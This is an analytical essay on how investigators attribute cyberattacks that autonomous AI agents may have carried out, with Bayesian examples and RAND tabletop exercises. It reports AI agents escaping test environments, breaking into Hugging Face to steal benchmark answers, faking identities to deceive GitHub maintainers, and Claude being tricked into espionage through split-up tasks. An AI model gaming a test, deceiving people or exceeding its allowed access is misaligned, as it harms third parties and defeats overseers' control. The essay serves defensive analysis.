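An analyst could have used motive better by starting with the files the intruder accessed instead of the news. As in the Norland case, what the intruder left alone matters as much as what it took. The agents had administrative control over parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the company hosts many models and datasets that a thief or spy might want. But the only customer files they opened were five datasets, all apparently related to tests of hacking ability, and few criminals or governments would have limited themselves to those.

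The following figures are invented to illustrate how strongly this evidence might favor some suspects over others. The four suspects are criminals, a state, a person who wanted the test's answers, and an AI that was taking the test. The last two would very probably open only those datasets, so each gets a likelihood of 0.5. A state gets 0.005 and criminals get 0.001. Nobody seems to have steered the agents, and the likelihood of that evidence is 0.9 for an AI taking the test and 0.1 for each of the others.

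| Suspect | At the start | After the choice of files | After the lack of human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 60% | 1% | 0.5% |
| A state | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| A person who wanted the answers | 8% | 77% | 30% |
| An AI taking the test | 2% | 19% | 68% |

The choice of files nearly rules out the usual suspects, but distinguishing an AI that wants to pass a test from a person who wants the same answers requires the technical evidence. If the analysts had left the AI off their list of suspects, they would have ended up 95% sure that a person was responsible.

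The most likely suspect would have been someone at an AI company that hoped to raise its model's score. That could have meant OpenAI or any other company that might run the test. Defenders reasoning from motive could therefore have identified the right company but falsely accused it of ordering the theft of the answers.

It also would not have shown which company to approach. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute, the University of California, Santa Barbara and Arizona State University designed ExploitGym (Willison, 2026), and others besides OpenAI were interested in its solutions.

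This reasoning benefits from hindsight. On 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had reached its customers' data, and it published the detail about the five datasets only after OpenAI's admission. The agents also took four private code repositories and credentials for the company's cloud services, private network and messaging platform, which by the usual rules of thumb suggests a competitor, a criminal or a spy. The agents took these mostly to get further in, but an analyst with an incomplete list of losses could not easily have distinguished them from the agents' actual target.

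Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, found the agent's apparently independent choice of Hugging Face one of the most surprising parts of the attack, although the choice makes sense once the test is explained. Shea-Blymyer compared the agent to a student who gets out of a locked exam room and goes to the teacher's house for the answers.

On 20 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone who read that announcement alongside Hugging Face's could already have suspected an AI under test. By then, the two companies had nearly finished matching their evidence.

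### The fake contributors on GitHub

A few days later, AI agents tried to deceive people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that the agents took against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

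In the most serious case, between 25 and 28 July, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It studied the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people, and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent also sent deceptive emails to real developers. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

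The people affected realised that the code was malicious, but AISI does not say whom they blamed. They had no particular reason to suspect an AI, since they had been arguing with what looked like several human contributors. AISI later worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had dealt with.

An investigator working only from GitHub's records would have seen accounts vouching for one another, connections through Tor (a network that hides where traffic comes from) and an attempt to plant harmful code in software that other people use. Judging by who would benefit, the investigator would have suspected someone who wanted to attack the project's users. The attacker was actually an AI agent trying to solve an exercise on a simulated network. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had convinced it that it had to go beyond the exercise to solve it.

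The agent may not have known that its victims were real. AISI's evidence is mixed, and it cannot yet determine when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. A human who spends days deceiving a maintainer intends to deceive somebody, but an AI that thinks the maintainer is part of an exercise has a goal without any grievance, customer or enemy that an investigator could discover.

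The agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Analysts normally attribute activity under one account to one operator or team, but here several agents in separate runs had worked under the same invented names without any person arranging it.

AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor on the morning of 28 July, and the team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes. By about an hour after the alert, they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They did not have to guess at a motive because they already suspected their own test and had its records.

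Anthropic's other disclosures are less relevant to what victims believed. According to DHInsights, Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In one case, 15 real computers ran malicious code that a model had uploaded as a software package. Meta made a similar admission in early August, about a model that broke into an outside company during a test.

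In each of these cases, the public learned who was responsible from the organisation that had made the AI or was running the test. The 2026 incidents are therefore a sample of only those attacks that the responsible organisation discovered and disclosed. Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days* remarks that most organisations would have quietly buried a report like AISI's. If other laboratories did so, or never noticed what their agents had done, their victims may have recorded those intrusions as the work of unknown criminals, and nobody outside can count such cases. Had AISI kept quiet, the maintainer would have had only a few invented names, and anyone who investigated would have looked for the people behind them.

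## Whom do officials suspect when an attack has no known author?

OpenAI admitted within two weeks that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and nobody had died, so no government had to choose a response before it knew who the attacker was. US officials have rehearsed a much worse case in an exercise that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, began running in spring 2025. In the exercise, a cyberattack kills people and nobody can say who launched it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs.

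### An attack on Los Angeles

The players acted as the senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours, had 11 to 14 players and required no preparation. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, and RAND asked the players to assume that technology and world politics had not changed much by then.

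In the first turn, an unknown attacker has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The players must discuss who might be responsible and recommend a response to the president.

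In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They are a rogue AI that nobody controls, and RAND's outline describes them as acting "without known motives".

### Why the players asked about China

RAND's analysts used the notes from all four runs to identify seven issues on which the players' decisions depended. The first on their list was "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC [People's Republic of China] Involvement?" Every group discussed who was most likely to be responsible. China is the only suspect in the heading, although Smith and colleagues do not say that players always raised it first.

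They do not explain why China stood out, but the briefing probably contributed. In RAND's outline of the first turn, the government considers military options against "implicated state actors", so states were already suspects before the discussion began. The players were also supposed to assume the politics of 2025, when many people in Washington considered China the United States' main rival.

China also mattered to every response the players considered, either as the enemy or as a country whose help they needed. An official may reasonably ask about the suspect who would change the plan most before asking about the most likely one, so the players' question about China does not show that they thought it was guilty.

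Washington has continued to rehearse for a Chinese attack. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, ran an exercise in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on it the day after OpenAI's admission. In October the organisers of another exercise warned that the United States should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting a war, according to *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such exercises teach officials how to respond to China but give them little practice in working out whether China is responsible, because the organisers make China the attacker in advance.

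The attacks in RAND's scenario were worldwide, which is weak evidence against China being responsible. A government preparing to move against Taiwan would gain from chaos in American power stations, but much less from similar chaos all over the world. The evidence is weak because malware can spread further than its makers intended, and an attacker might strike widely to hide its real target. Still, the full list of victims was useful in the Sony and Olympic cases, and Smith and colleagues do not mention any player using this kind of evidence.

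### Three incompatible responses

The players wanted to do very different things depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspect | What the players thought the United States should do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop China moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
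| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation against an AI. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI seem easier to combine, because Chinese help would benefit both. The hardest choice was therefore whether to confront China or work with it.

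If the United States confronted China over an attack by a rogue AI, it would lose the partner it most needed, and the AI agents would have more time to spread. China would see American forces mobilising over an attack China had not carried out. If the agents had hit Chinese systems too, China's own advisers might ask who benefited and suspect the United States. If China was responsible and the United States cooperated with it, the United States would share information about its damaged networks with the attacker and might leave Taiwan exposed.

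A simple calculation shows how confident officials would need to be before confronting China. Let p be the probability that China is responsible, W the cost of wrongly confronting it and M the cost of wrongly cooperating with it. The expected cost of confrontation is (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of cooperation is p × M. Confrontation is the less costly choice only if

p > W / (W + M)

Suppose a needless confrontation would be three times as harmful as a mistaken partnership, so that W is 9 and M is 3. The United States should then confront China only if p is above 9/12, or 75%. In the railway example, state A's probability was 90% without the AI on the list and 50% with it. With a threshold of 75%, leaving the AI off the list would have been enough to cause a confrontation with A, even if A was innocent. If a mistaken partnership were instead three times as harmful as a needless confrontation,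 the threshold would be 25%, and either list would have led to a confrontation with A. Nobody at RAND estimated these harms, and officials would find it hard to do so in the middle of a crisis.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. In the scenario, the government learned the truth after a week, but by then the agents had spread so widely that many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible. Players in every run worried about further attacks. They said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. Officials who feared another attack would therefore be under pressure to act when they had the least evidence about who was responsible.

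Players looked for "no-regret responses" that would make sense whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures let a government do something useful before it names anyone, which reduces the harm from a wrong attribution. But the government still has to decide how to treat China, because whether to share information with China or move forces against it depends on who is responsible.

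### A psychology of rogue AI

The players learned in the second turn that the attacker was an AI, but this did not settle how to respond. The agents did not communicate, and the players had to judge what the agents wanted before recommending what to do. The players said they needed to better understand a rogue AI's motivations and psychology, partly so that they could communicate with it.

This request is understandable, because the players could not say whether the agents wanted anything the United States could offer or withhold. When officials face a hostile government, they can ask whether it wants territory, money or recognition, and whether a threat or an offer might change its behaviour. But a general psychology of rogue AI may be impossible, because an agent that wants computing power, one trying to pass a test and one following old orders would respond differently to the same offer.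 Officials who tried to write one could also easily fall into mirror-imaging and describe a ruthless human.

The players asked for other capabilities that depend less on guessing what the attacker was thinking. They wanted to trace the agents' origin or owner quickly, and to tell whether an attack by an AI was accidental or intentional. They also discussed capturing copies of the model to study. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary expertise work for private companies, so the government might have to rely on AI laboratories. In a real case, one of those laboratories might be the source of the agents, as OpenAI was in July 2026.

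Although the players did not know the agents' goals, in every run they wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. An agent that cares about staying in operation might respond to such an attack very differently from one that does not, so here too the players would have been acting on a guess about motive.

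The players also worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and they wanted ways to deter this. Asking "who benefits?" is sound here because a state that had nothing to do with an attack may still exploit it, and officials can prepare for that without accusing anyone. But the preparations could look like an accusation to other states, particularly if they involved moving forces near Taiwan.

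To reduce this danger, players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, and wanted it in place before a crisis. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), the columnist Cory Alpert described President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that September as a chance for the two countries to agree on guard rails. On the second day of the visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers.

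### What the exercises can and cannot show

Only 50 people took part in the four runs, 17 of them current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in the fourth run were officials, compared with one of the 12 in the third. The results therefore only partly reflect how officials think.

Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected China, terrorists or an AI, or how many changed their minds, so nobody can calculate from the exercises how often a group would have blamed the wrong party. RAND's team also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

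The exercises cannot show whether officials would think of a rogue AI unprompted. RAND calls the series "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), and in the outline of the first turn the government is already considering shutting down digital systems "to contain AI agents". People invited to such an event had good reason to suspect an AI, and officials in a real crisis might not. The players also did not have to identify the attacker themselves, because RAND told them in the second turn. The finding that the response depended on the attribution is better supported, because it came up in every run.

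Officials can be confused about an attack even when they know who is behind it. RAND's European branch ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals used a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials knew who the attackers were, but they had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

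Another set of RAND exercises offers little support for the idea that officials suspect states of an attack when the real cause is an accident. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior officials. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to design, causing a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The main issues that Shenk and colleagues list include how much AI adds to biological threats and at what point a conflict would escalate, but not who released the virus or whether the release was deliberate.

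The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on particular "threat actors". A government that watches only hostile groups will be badly prepared for an accident in a laboratory nobody considered hostile. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would detect an outbreak whatever its cause.

### Experiments on blame

Studies of how people assign blame have included more participants than an exercise can, but mostly members of the public rather than officials. Public opinion matters because it can push a government to accuse someone sooner, as in the accusation game of Edwards and colleagues. Players in two of the Robot Insurgency runs discussed the public's reaction and worried about panic.

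Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, had 402 American adults read about a fictional terrorist bombing that caused hundreds of casualties, either in the United States or in a foreign country. In both cases, intelligence agencies and the media suspected the Sons of Freedom, an invented group that wanted foreign troops to leave its homeland. Some participants read that the group had claimed the attack, and others read that it had not.

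When nobody had claimed the attack, 51% of people whose own country was the target were at least somewhat confident that the Sons of Freedom were responsible, compared with 34% of people reading about an attack on a foreign country. Both groups had the same evidence. When the Sons of Freedom had claimed the attack, the target country made no significant difference.

Pischedda and colleagues think that anger explains part of the gap. Across all versions, 33% of people whose own country was attacked chose anger as the best description of how they felt, and 12% chose confusion. Among the others, 20% chose anger and 27% chose confusion. Earlier research suggests that anger makes people feel certain, want someone to blame and pay less attention to evidence that doesn't fit. Pischedda and colleagues add that anger may make people too quick to rule out an accident, although they did not test this.

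The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to cyberattacks by an AI. Only about 100 people read each version, so by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The attack was a bombing, which the researchers chose partly because they expected it to cause more anger than a cyberattack would. They tested ordinary citizens, though they cite other studies in which officials responded much as the public did. The possible answers were the Sons of Freedom, another terrorist group, the group's home country, the target country and some other country, so anyone who suspected an accident or a machine had no suitable answer.

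*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,025 Americans judged possible responses to cyberattacks. The suspected country and the certainty of the attribution varied. People were less willing to support retaliation when the attribution was less certain. But they gave rival countries the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies, and when the evidence was unclear they relied on their existing opinion of the suspected country. If an AI's attack left officials with an uncertain case against China, many Americans would probably assume China was responsible.

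Politics within the United States also affects these judgements. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* reports, from survey data and two experiments, that Americans are polarised over the threat from Russian hackers. Gomez's *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations* (2019) used experiments with invented scenarios and concluded that mental shortcuts and motivated reasoning (reaching the conclusion one prefers) play a crucial role in how people judge cyber operations.

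The public may not suspect a government. Ryan Shandler, a political scientist who worked on the larger experiment, said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that people who don't know who is behind an attack imagine "one bad guy in his mom's basement". This suspect differs from the one RAND's players asked about, but is still a person.

Officials do not always act on their suspicions. Pischedda and colleagues recall that after suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in 2000, the US government suspected al Qaeda, which had already vowed to drive American forces from Muslim lands. Presidents Clinton and Bush both decided not to retaliate because they could not establish responsibility with certainty. The suspicion was correct, so waiting for proof let al Qaeda go unpunished. If the attacker were a rogue AI, the same caution might prevent a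 war with an innocent country.

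## Could investigators blame an AI wrongly?

An investigator who considers rogue AIs as suspects may wrongly blame one. A person may have ordered an AI to carry out the attack, or there may have been no attack.

### Six days of outages

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights in the United States, and a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments at several other banks. Parts of Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency also failed. Many people feared a cyberattack. Segal (2026) notes in *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* that the United States was at war with Iran, federal agencies had warned that Iranian hackers were targeting industrial equipment, and French authorities had just blamed Iran for spoiling the food in hundreds of supermarket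 refrigerators. This made Iran as obvious a suspect as Iraq had been in the Solar Sunrise case.

None of the affected organisations reported hackers, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said no state was behind the failures. Segal writes that suspicion then turned to AI. The FAA had introduced an AI tool for managing air traffic a few days before the flights stopped, although the transportation secretary said it had no connection to the core radar systems.

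The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI," using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". A contact in the technology industry had suggested to him that programs that write and repair code might be overwhelming older systems. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the interview under a headline about an attack by "rogue AI". But Mullin had described malfunctioning software, and said in the same interview that he was 98% certain there was no cyberattack. *Mullin faces internal criticism over outage claims* (Stan, 2026) reported that his theory drew quiet criticism inside the administration.

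Others made stronger claims with less evidence. *The Airports Went Dark*, a private newsletter (Coleman, 2026), listed several months of failures with ordinary explanations or none, and concluded that AI was behind some of them. Coleman admitted having no proof but said nobody could disprove the claim, because the companies own the logs. Unavailable logs are not evidence of an AI attack, since they would be just as unavailable if the cause were an Iranian attack or a faulty cable.

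The organisations themselves gave the following causes, most of which appear in ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

| Organisation | Date in November | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 | A dormant software defect, extra traffic and reduced server capacity |
| FAA | 13 | The faulty installation of a router |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | A software bug |
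| Apple | 17 | An internal update |
| NSA | 17 | Scheduled routine maintenance |

Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that coincided. In July the company had begun installing a fix on the servers that route traffic to its online services. The fix had a defect that could freeze a server under certain loads, and Microsoft's tests missed it partly because they focused on weaker machines. About fifteen hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic for Teams, a chat and meeting service, onto the servers that also handled email. Nearly 14% of capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers froze, the remaining ones took over their traffic and froze too, until more than 80% had stopped responding.

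From outside, the system appeared to work for months and then collapse in under two hours, at the busiest time of the American day. The timing fitted an accident as well as an attack, because the load that triggered the defect was heaviest then, and an attacker might well have chosen the same time.

The FAA's problem began on 21 October, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician from L3Harris, the agency's network contractor, failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. On a second attempt, on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre-optic line prevented the router from configuring itself. The technician, unaware of the fault, forced the change through, which flooded a backup copper line with signals and brought down the network. L3Harris puts more weight on an incompatibility between two types of router. The FAA and L3Harris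 each have an interest in how the blame is divided, but both accounts explain the failure without an attacker.

### How good are these explanations?

Each organisation mostly investigated itself. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that no federal agency has published a single account covering all the failures. The government board created to review serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had "fully explained anything".

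Microsoft's explanation is the best supported, because it is detailed and the servers recovered after engineers restored the earlier version of the code. The FAA still calls its finding preliminary, although *FAA ground stop* (Kite, 2026) reports that the FBI and the router makers Juniper and Cisco helped to test its equipment. Chase offered little more than the phrase "software bug", though Lichtenberg cites an FBI official who traced the problem to a software release earlier the same day. The NSA's statement is the weakest evidence, since an agency with an intruder in its classified network would have good reason to say nothing about it. It is still very unlikely that a single attacker caused all five failures, because every one of these accounts would then have to be mistaken or false.

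The cluster of outages also made people suspicious. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that the tracking site Downdetector received nearly six million US problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. Coincidence produces clusters more often than people expect. If major outages occur independently at a rate of five every 30 days, a six-day period will contain one on average, and three or more about 8% of the time. A year has about sixty such periods, so around five of them would have three or more by chance.

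AI may have contributed indirectly. Researchers have used it to find serious flaws in widely used software, and organisations are hurrying to fix them, and can break their own systems in the process. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks this is what happened. This explanation does not fit every case, since the FAA was replacing old copper wiring, and a Microsoft executive said that AI tools had not caused the company's outage.

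Earlier accidents had also looked like attacks. When a system for pilots' safety notices failed in 2023 and grounded flights across the country, people feared a cyberattack, but the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to NPR. In February 2024, AT&T's mobile network went down for hours, and SecurityWeek reported that the company blamed "an incorrect process" during an expansion.

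An Illinois case from 2011 is more troubling, because investigators had what looked like technical evidence. A state intelligence centre reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a water utility near Springfield and destroyed a pump. Kim Zetter reported in Wired that the login from Russia belonged to one of the utility's own contractors, who had checked the system while on holiday there months before the pump failed. Federal investigators found no evidence of a break-in. Analysts had inferred an attack from a suspicious address, existing suspicion of Russia and the failure of a worn-out pump. An analyst today could make the same mistake with traces of an AI agent, because many companies now run such agents on their own networks for ordinary work.

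### A sponsor behind the AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its AI model Claude against about 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. When Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November, it estimated that AI agents had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

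The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and had split the operation into small, harmless-looking tasks. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. By Anthropic's account, people stepped in at only four to six important points in each intrusion, such as to approve the move from studying a network to attacking it.

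Humans directed this AI attack, but a victim could not easily have known that. The victim's logs would have shown thousands of requests, often several per second, and few traces of a person. Hugging Face saw much the same activity in July 2026, in an attack nobody had ordered. Such logs are good evidence about the operator, but they are about equally likely with or without a sponsor, so they should hardly change an investigator's view of who, if anyone, ordered the attack. The 80 to 90% figure doesn't help with that question either, because it covers only the work and not the choice of targets.

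Anthropic could see more than the victims could because the attackers were its customers, so it had their accounts and the instructions they typed. But its report gave the attribution without explaining it. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, later gave the news site CyberScoop some of the reasons. The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. They also mostly kept office hours and seemed to take a break for a Chinese holiday.

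Investigators used motive to support the technical evidence, as practitioners recommend, by comparing the targets with the ministry's interests. The office hours are a more surprising clue, because an AI can work all night. These agents depended on people to start them and approve their next steps, and those people worked office hours. A sponsor who automated the remaining human steps would erase this pattern, and would have reason to, since people may leave a trace whenever they rent a server or restart an agent.

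Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and files that other defenders could look for in their own networks. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted in Ars Technica that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. His doubt looks weaker after what AI agents did at Hugging Face eight months later. The objection about evidence still stands, because outsiders have to trust a company reporting on the misuse of its own product. They cannot check how much of its confidence came from the intruders' infrastructure and how much from guessing what China would want.

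### "The AI did it"

A sponsor could also admit that the AI belonged to it but claim that the AI had acted alone. Air Canada tried a milder version of this excuse after its website's chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about discounted fares. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia described the airline as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

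Governments have used human volunteers in a similar way. In June 2017 President Vladimir Putin denied that the Russian state hacked other countries but said that patriotic Russians might do so on their own initiative. An AI is a more convenient scapegoat than a volunteer, because investigators can't arrest it and offer it a lighter sentence for naming whoever gave the orders. The excuse has been believable since July 2026, because OpenAI's agents did attack a company without orders.

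The excuse is tempting when losing control of an AI costs less than ordering an attack. Let S be the punishment for ordering the attack, R the cost of admitting to a loss of control, q the probability that investigators could prove the order if the sponsor denied everything, and d the probability that they could still prove it after the excuse. Denial costs q × S on average. The excuse costs R for certain, and S as well if investigators disprove it, so it is the cheaper choice if

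R < (q − d) × S

With S at 100, q at 0.6 and d at 0.2, a sponsor benefits from the excuse whenever admitting a loss of control harms it by less than 40. The excuse helps most when investigators have already traced the sponsor's AI, and is useless to a sponsor that is unlikely to be caught.

The law partly closes this gap. Under the United Nations International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of private people who follow its instructions, and for those of its own officials even when they exceed their orders. The articles do not mention AI agents, but a navy that lost control of one would struggle to argue that it was less responsible for the agent than for a disobedient sailor. In the United States, hacking charges generally require intent, which someone who claims to have lost control of an AI would deny. Krishnan (2026) reports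 in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face product-liability standards, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it meant no harm.

Such rules would raise R and make the false excuse less attractive, but they would also discourage honest admissions like those of 2026. They would not deter a gang or a hostile government that no court can reach.

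The players in RAND's exercises wanted to know quickly whether an AI attack was accidental, because an accident would give them a reason not to retaliate. A government that wants to avoid a war might choose to believe a rival that calls its sabotage a malfunction, and the rival would have reason to try again.

OpenAI's claim that nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face is more credible than an unsupported denial because outside researchers could examine the agents' messages and reasoning. A military would be unlikely to allow that. It could also prepare for a denial by having its agents attack a few irrelevant victims, so that the choice of targets looked aimless.

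### Attacks that seem to make no sense

Investigators who find no human motive for an attack may wrongly conclude that an AI carried it out. An attack by a rogue AI may look pointless, but so do many other events, most of them far more common.

The following figures are invented. They describe 10,000 serious computer failures and assume that an analyst can see no human purpose in 80% of the accidents, 80% of the rogue AI attacks and 10% of the human attacks.

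| Cause | All failures | Failures with no visible purpose | Share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 9,000 | 7,200 | 98.5% |
| Human attacker | 990 | 99 | 1.4% |
| Rogue AI | 10 | 8 | 0.1% |

Nearly all the senseless failures are accidents. If the analyst then finds proof of an intrusion, accidents are ruled out, and the probability that a rogue AI was responsible is 8 in 107, or about 7%. That is higher than the 1% of all attacks that rogue AIs carry out, so senselessness is some evidence of a rogue AI, but humans are still responsible for more than nine in ten of the senseless attacks. If rogue AIs carried out 100 of the 1,000 attacks instead of 10, the probability would be 47%. As with the priors in the railway case, nobody yet knows which number is closer to the truth.

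Human attacks can look senseless because the attackers are incompetent. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread to about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself anyway, in case an administrator had faked the answer. Copies piled up until the machines became unusable, which did not benefit Morris. An investigator reasoning from the damage would have looked for someone with a motive for sabotage. If the same thing happened today and the investigator found no such motive, they might wrongly suspect an AI.

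Other human motives are simply hidden from investigators. The attack on Dyn made little sense until investigators learned that the attackers had been after a games network. An intruder may be practising for a later attack, working for a customer unknown to investigators, or settling a private quarrel. Analysts will often fail to discover such a motive, as much because of gaps in their own information as because of anything about the attacker.

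Odd behaviour during the intrusion is ambiguous too. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Few human spies would make those mistakes, so an investigator who noticed them could correctly infer that an AI was at work, but not that it was acting on its own, because it was working for somebody.

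## How can investigators find an attacker whose motive they cannot guess?

Investigators can learn a good deal about an attacker without knowing its motive. Every intruder acts at particular times, writes in a particular way and runs on computers that belong to somebody. This evidence is usually better for identifying the operator than the sponsor.

### Speed and working hours

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions in under five days, or at least one every 25 seconds on average. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to watch for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".

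Fast replies show that no person was typing, but they don't distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary attack script. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) found that AI agents typically replied to a server within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds to read and type. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked the study's servers also replied within 1.7 seconds. Adaptation is a better sign of an AI agent, because an agent can read an unexpected error message and respond to it appropriately, while a script can do so only if its author foresaw the error.

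An agent's pauses may be more informative than its speed. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) suggest that an agent that stops at decision points may be waiting for a person to review its work. In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people stepped in only four to six times per intrusion. If investigators can identify those moments, they may be able to work out the operators' pattern of life, such as their working hours, even when the attack was mostly automatic.

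Investigators would not need many approvals to infer a time zone. Somebody who works nine hours a day, five days a week, is at work for 45 of the week's 168 hours, or 27%. The probability that six randomly timed approvals would all fall within those hours is 0.27⁶, or about 0.04%. Across 24 time zones, the probability that they would fit at least one zone's office hours by chance is at most 0.9%. Two approvals would fit by chance more than a third of the time, which agrees with Steffens's remark that two timestamps make no pattern. The six approvals must come from different days, though, because six in one afternoon would fit several zones. A time zone also contains several countries, as it did in the Norland case.

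An attack that runs without pauses or regular working hours suggests that nobody was supervising the AI agent closely, but a sponsor could still have given it a target and left it to work. Working hours are good evidence about human hackers because few will work odd hours just to mislead analysts. They are weaker evidence about an AI agent, which can run at any hour.

The times when an agent is active can still show something about the organisation that runs it. OpenAI's agents could attack only while OpenAI was running its tests, and the company interrupted those tests in early July. Investigators could compare the times in the victim's logs with the times when a suspected company's systems started and stopped. A close match over several interruptions would be strong evidence of a link, and activity during a shutdown would be evidence against it. Investigators can do this only if they already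 have a suspect and can get its records.

### Decoys that catch AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer, account or file that has no legitimate users, so anybody who touches it is worth investigating. Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace the idea to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's computers.

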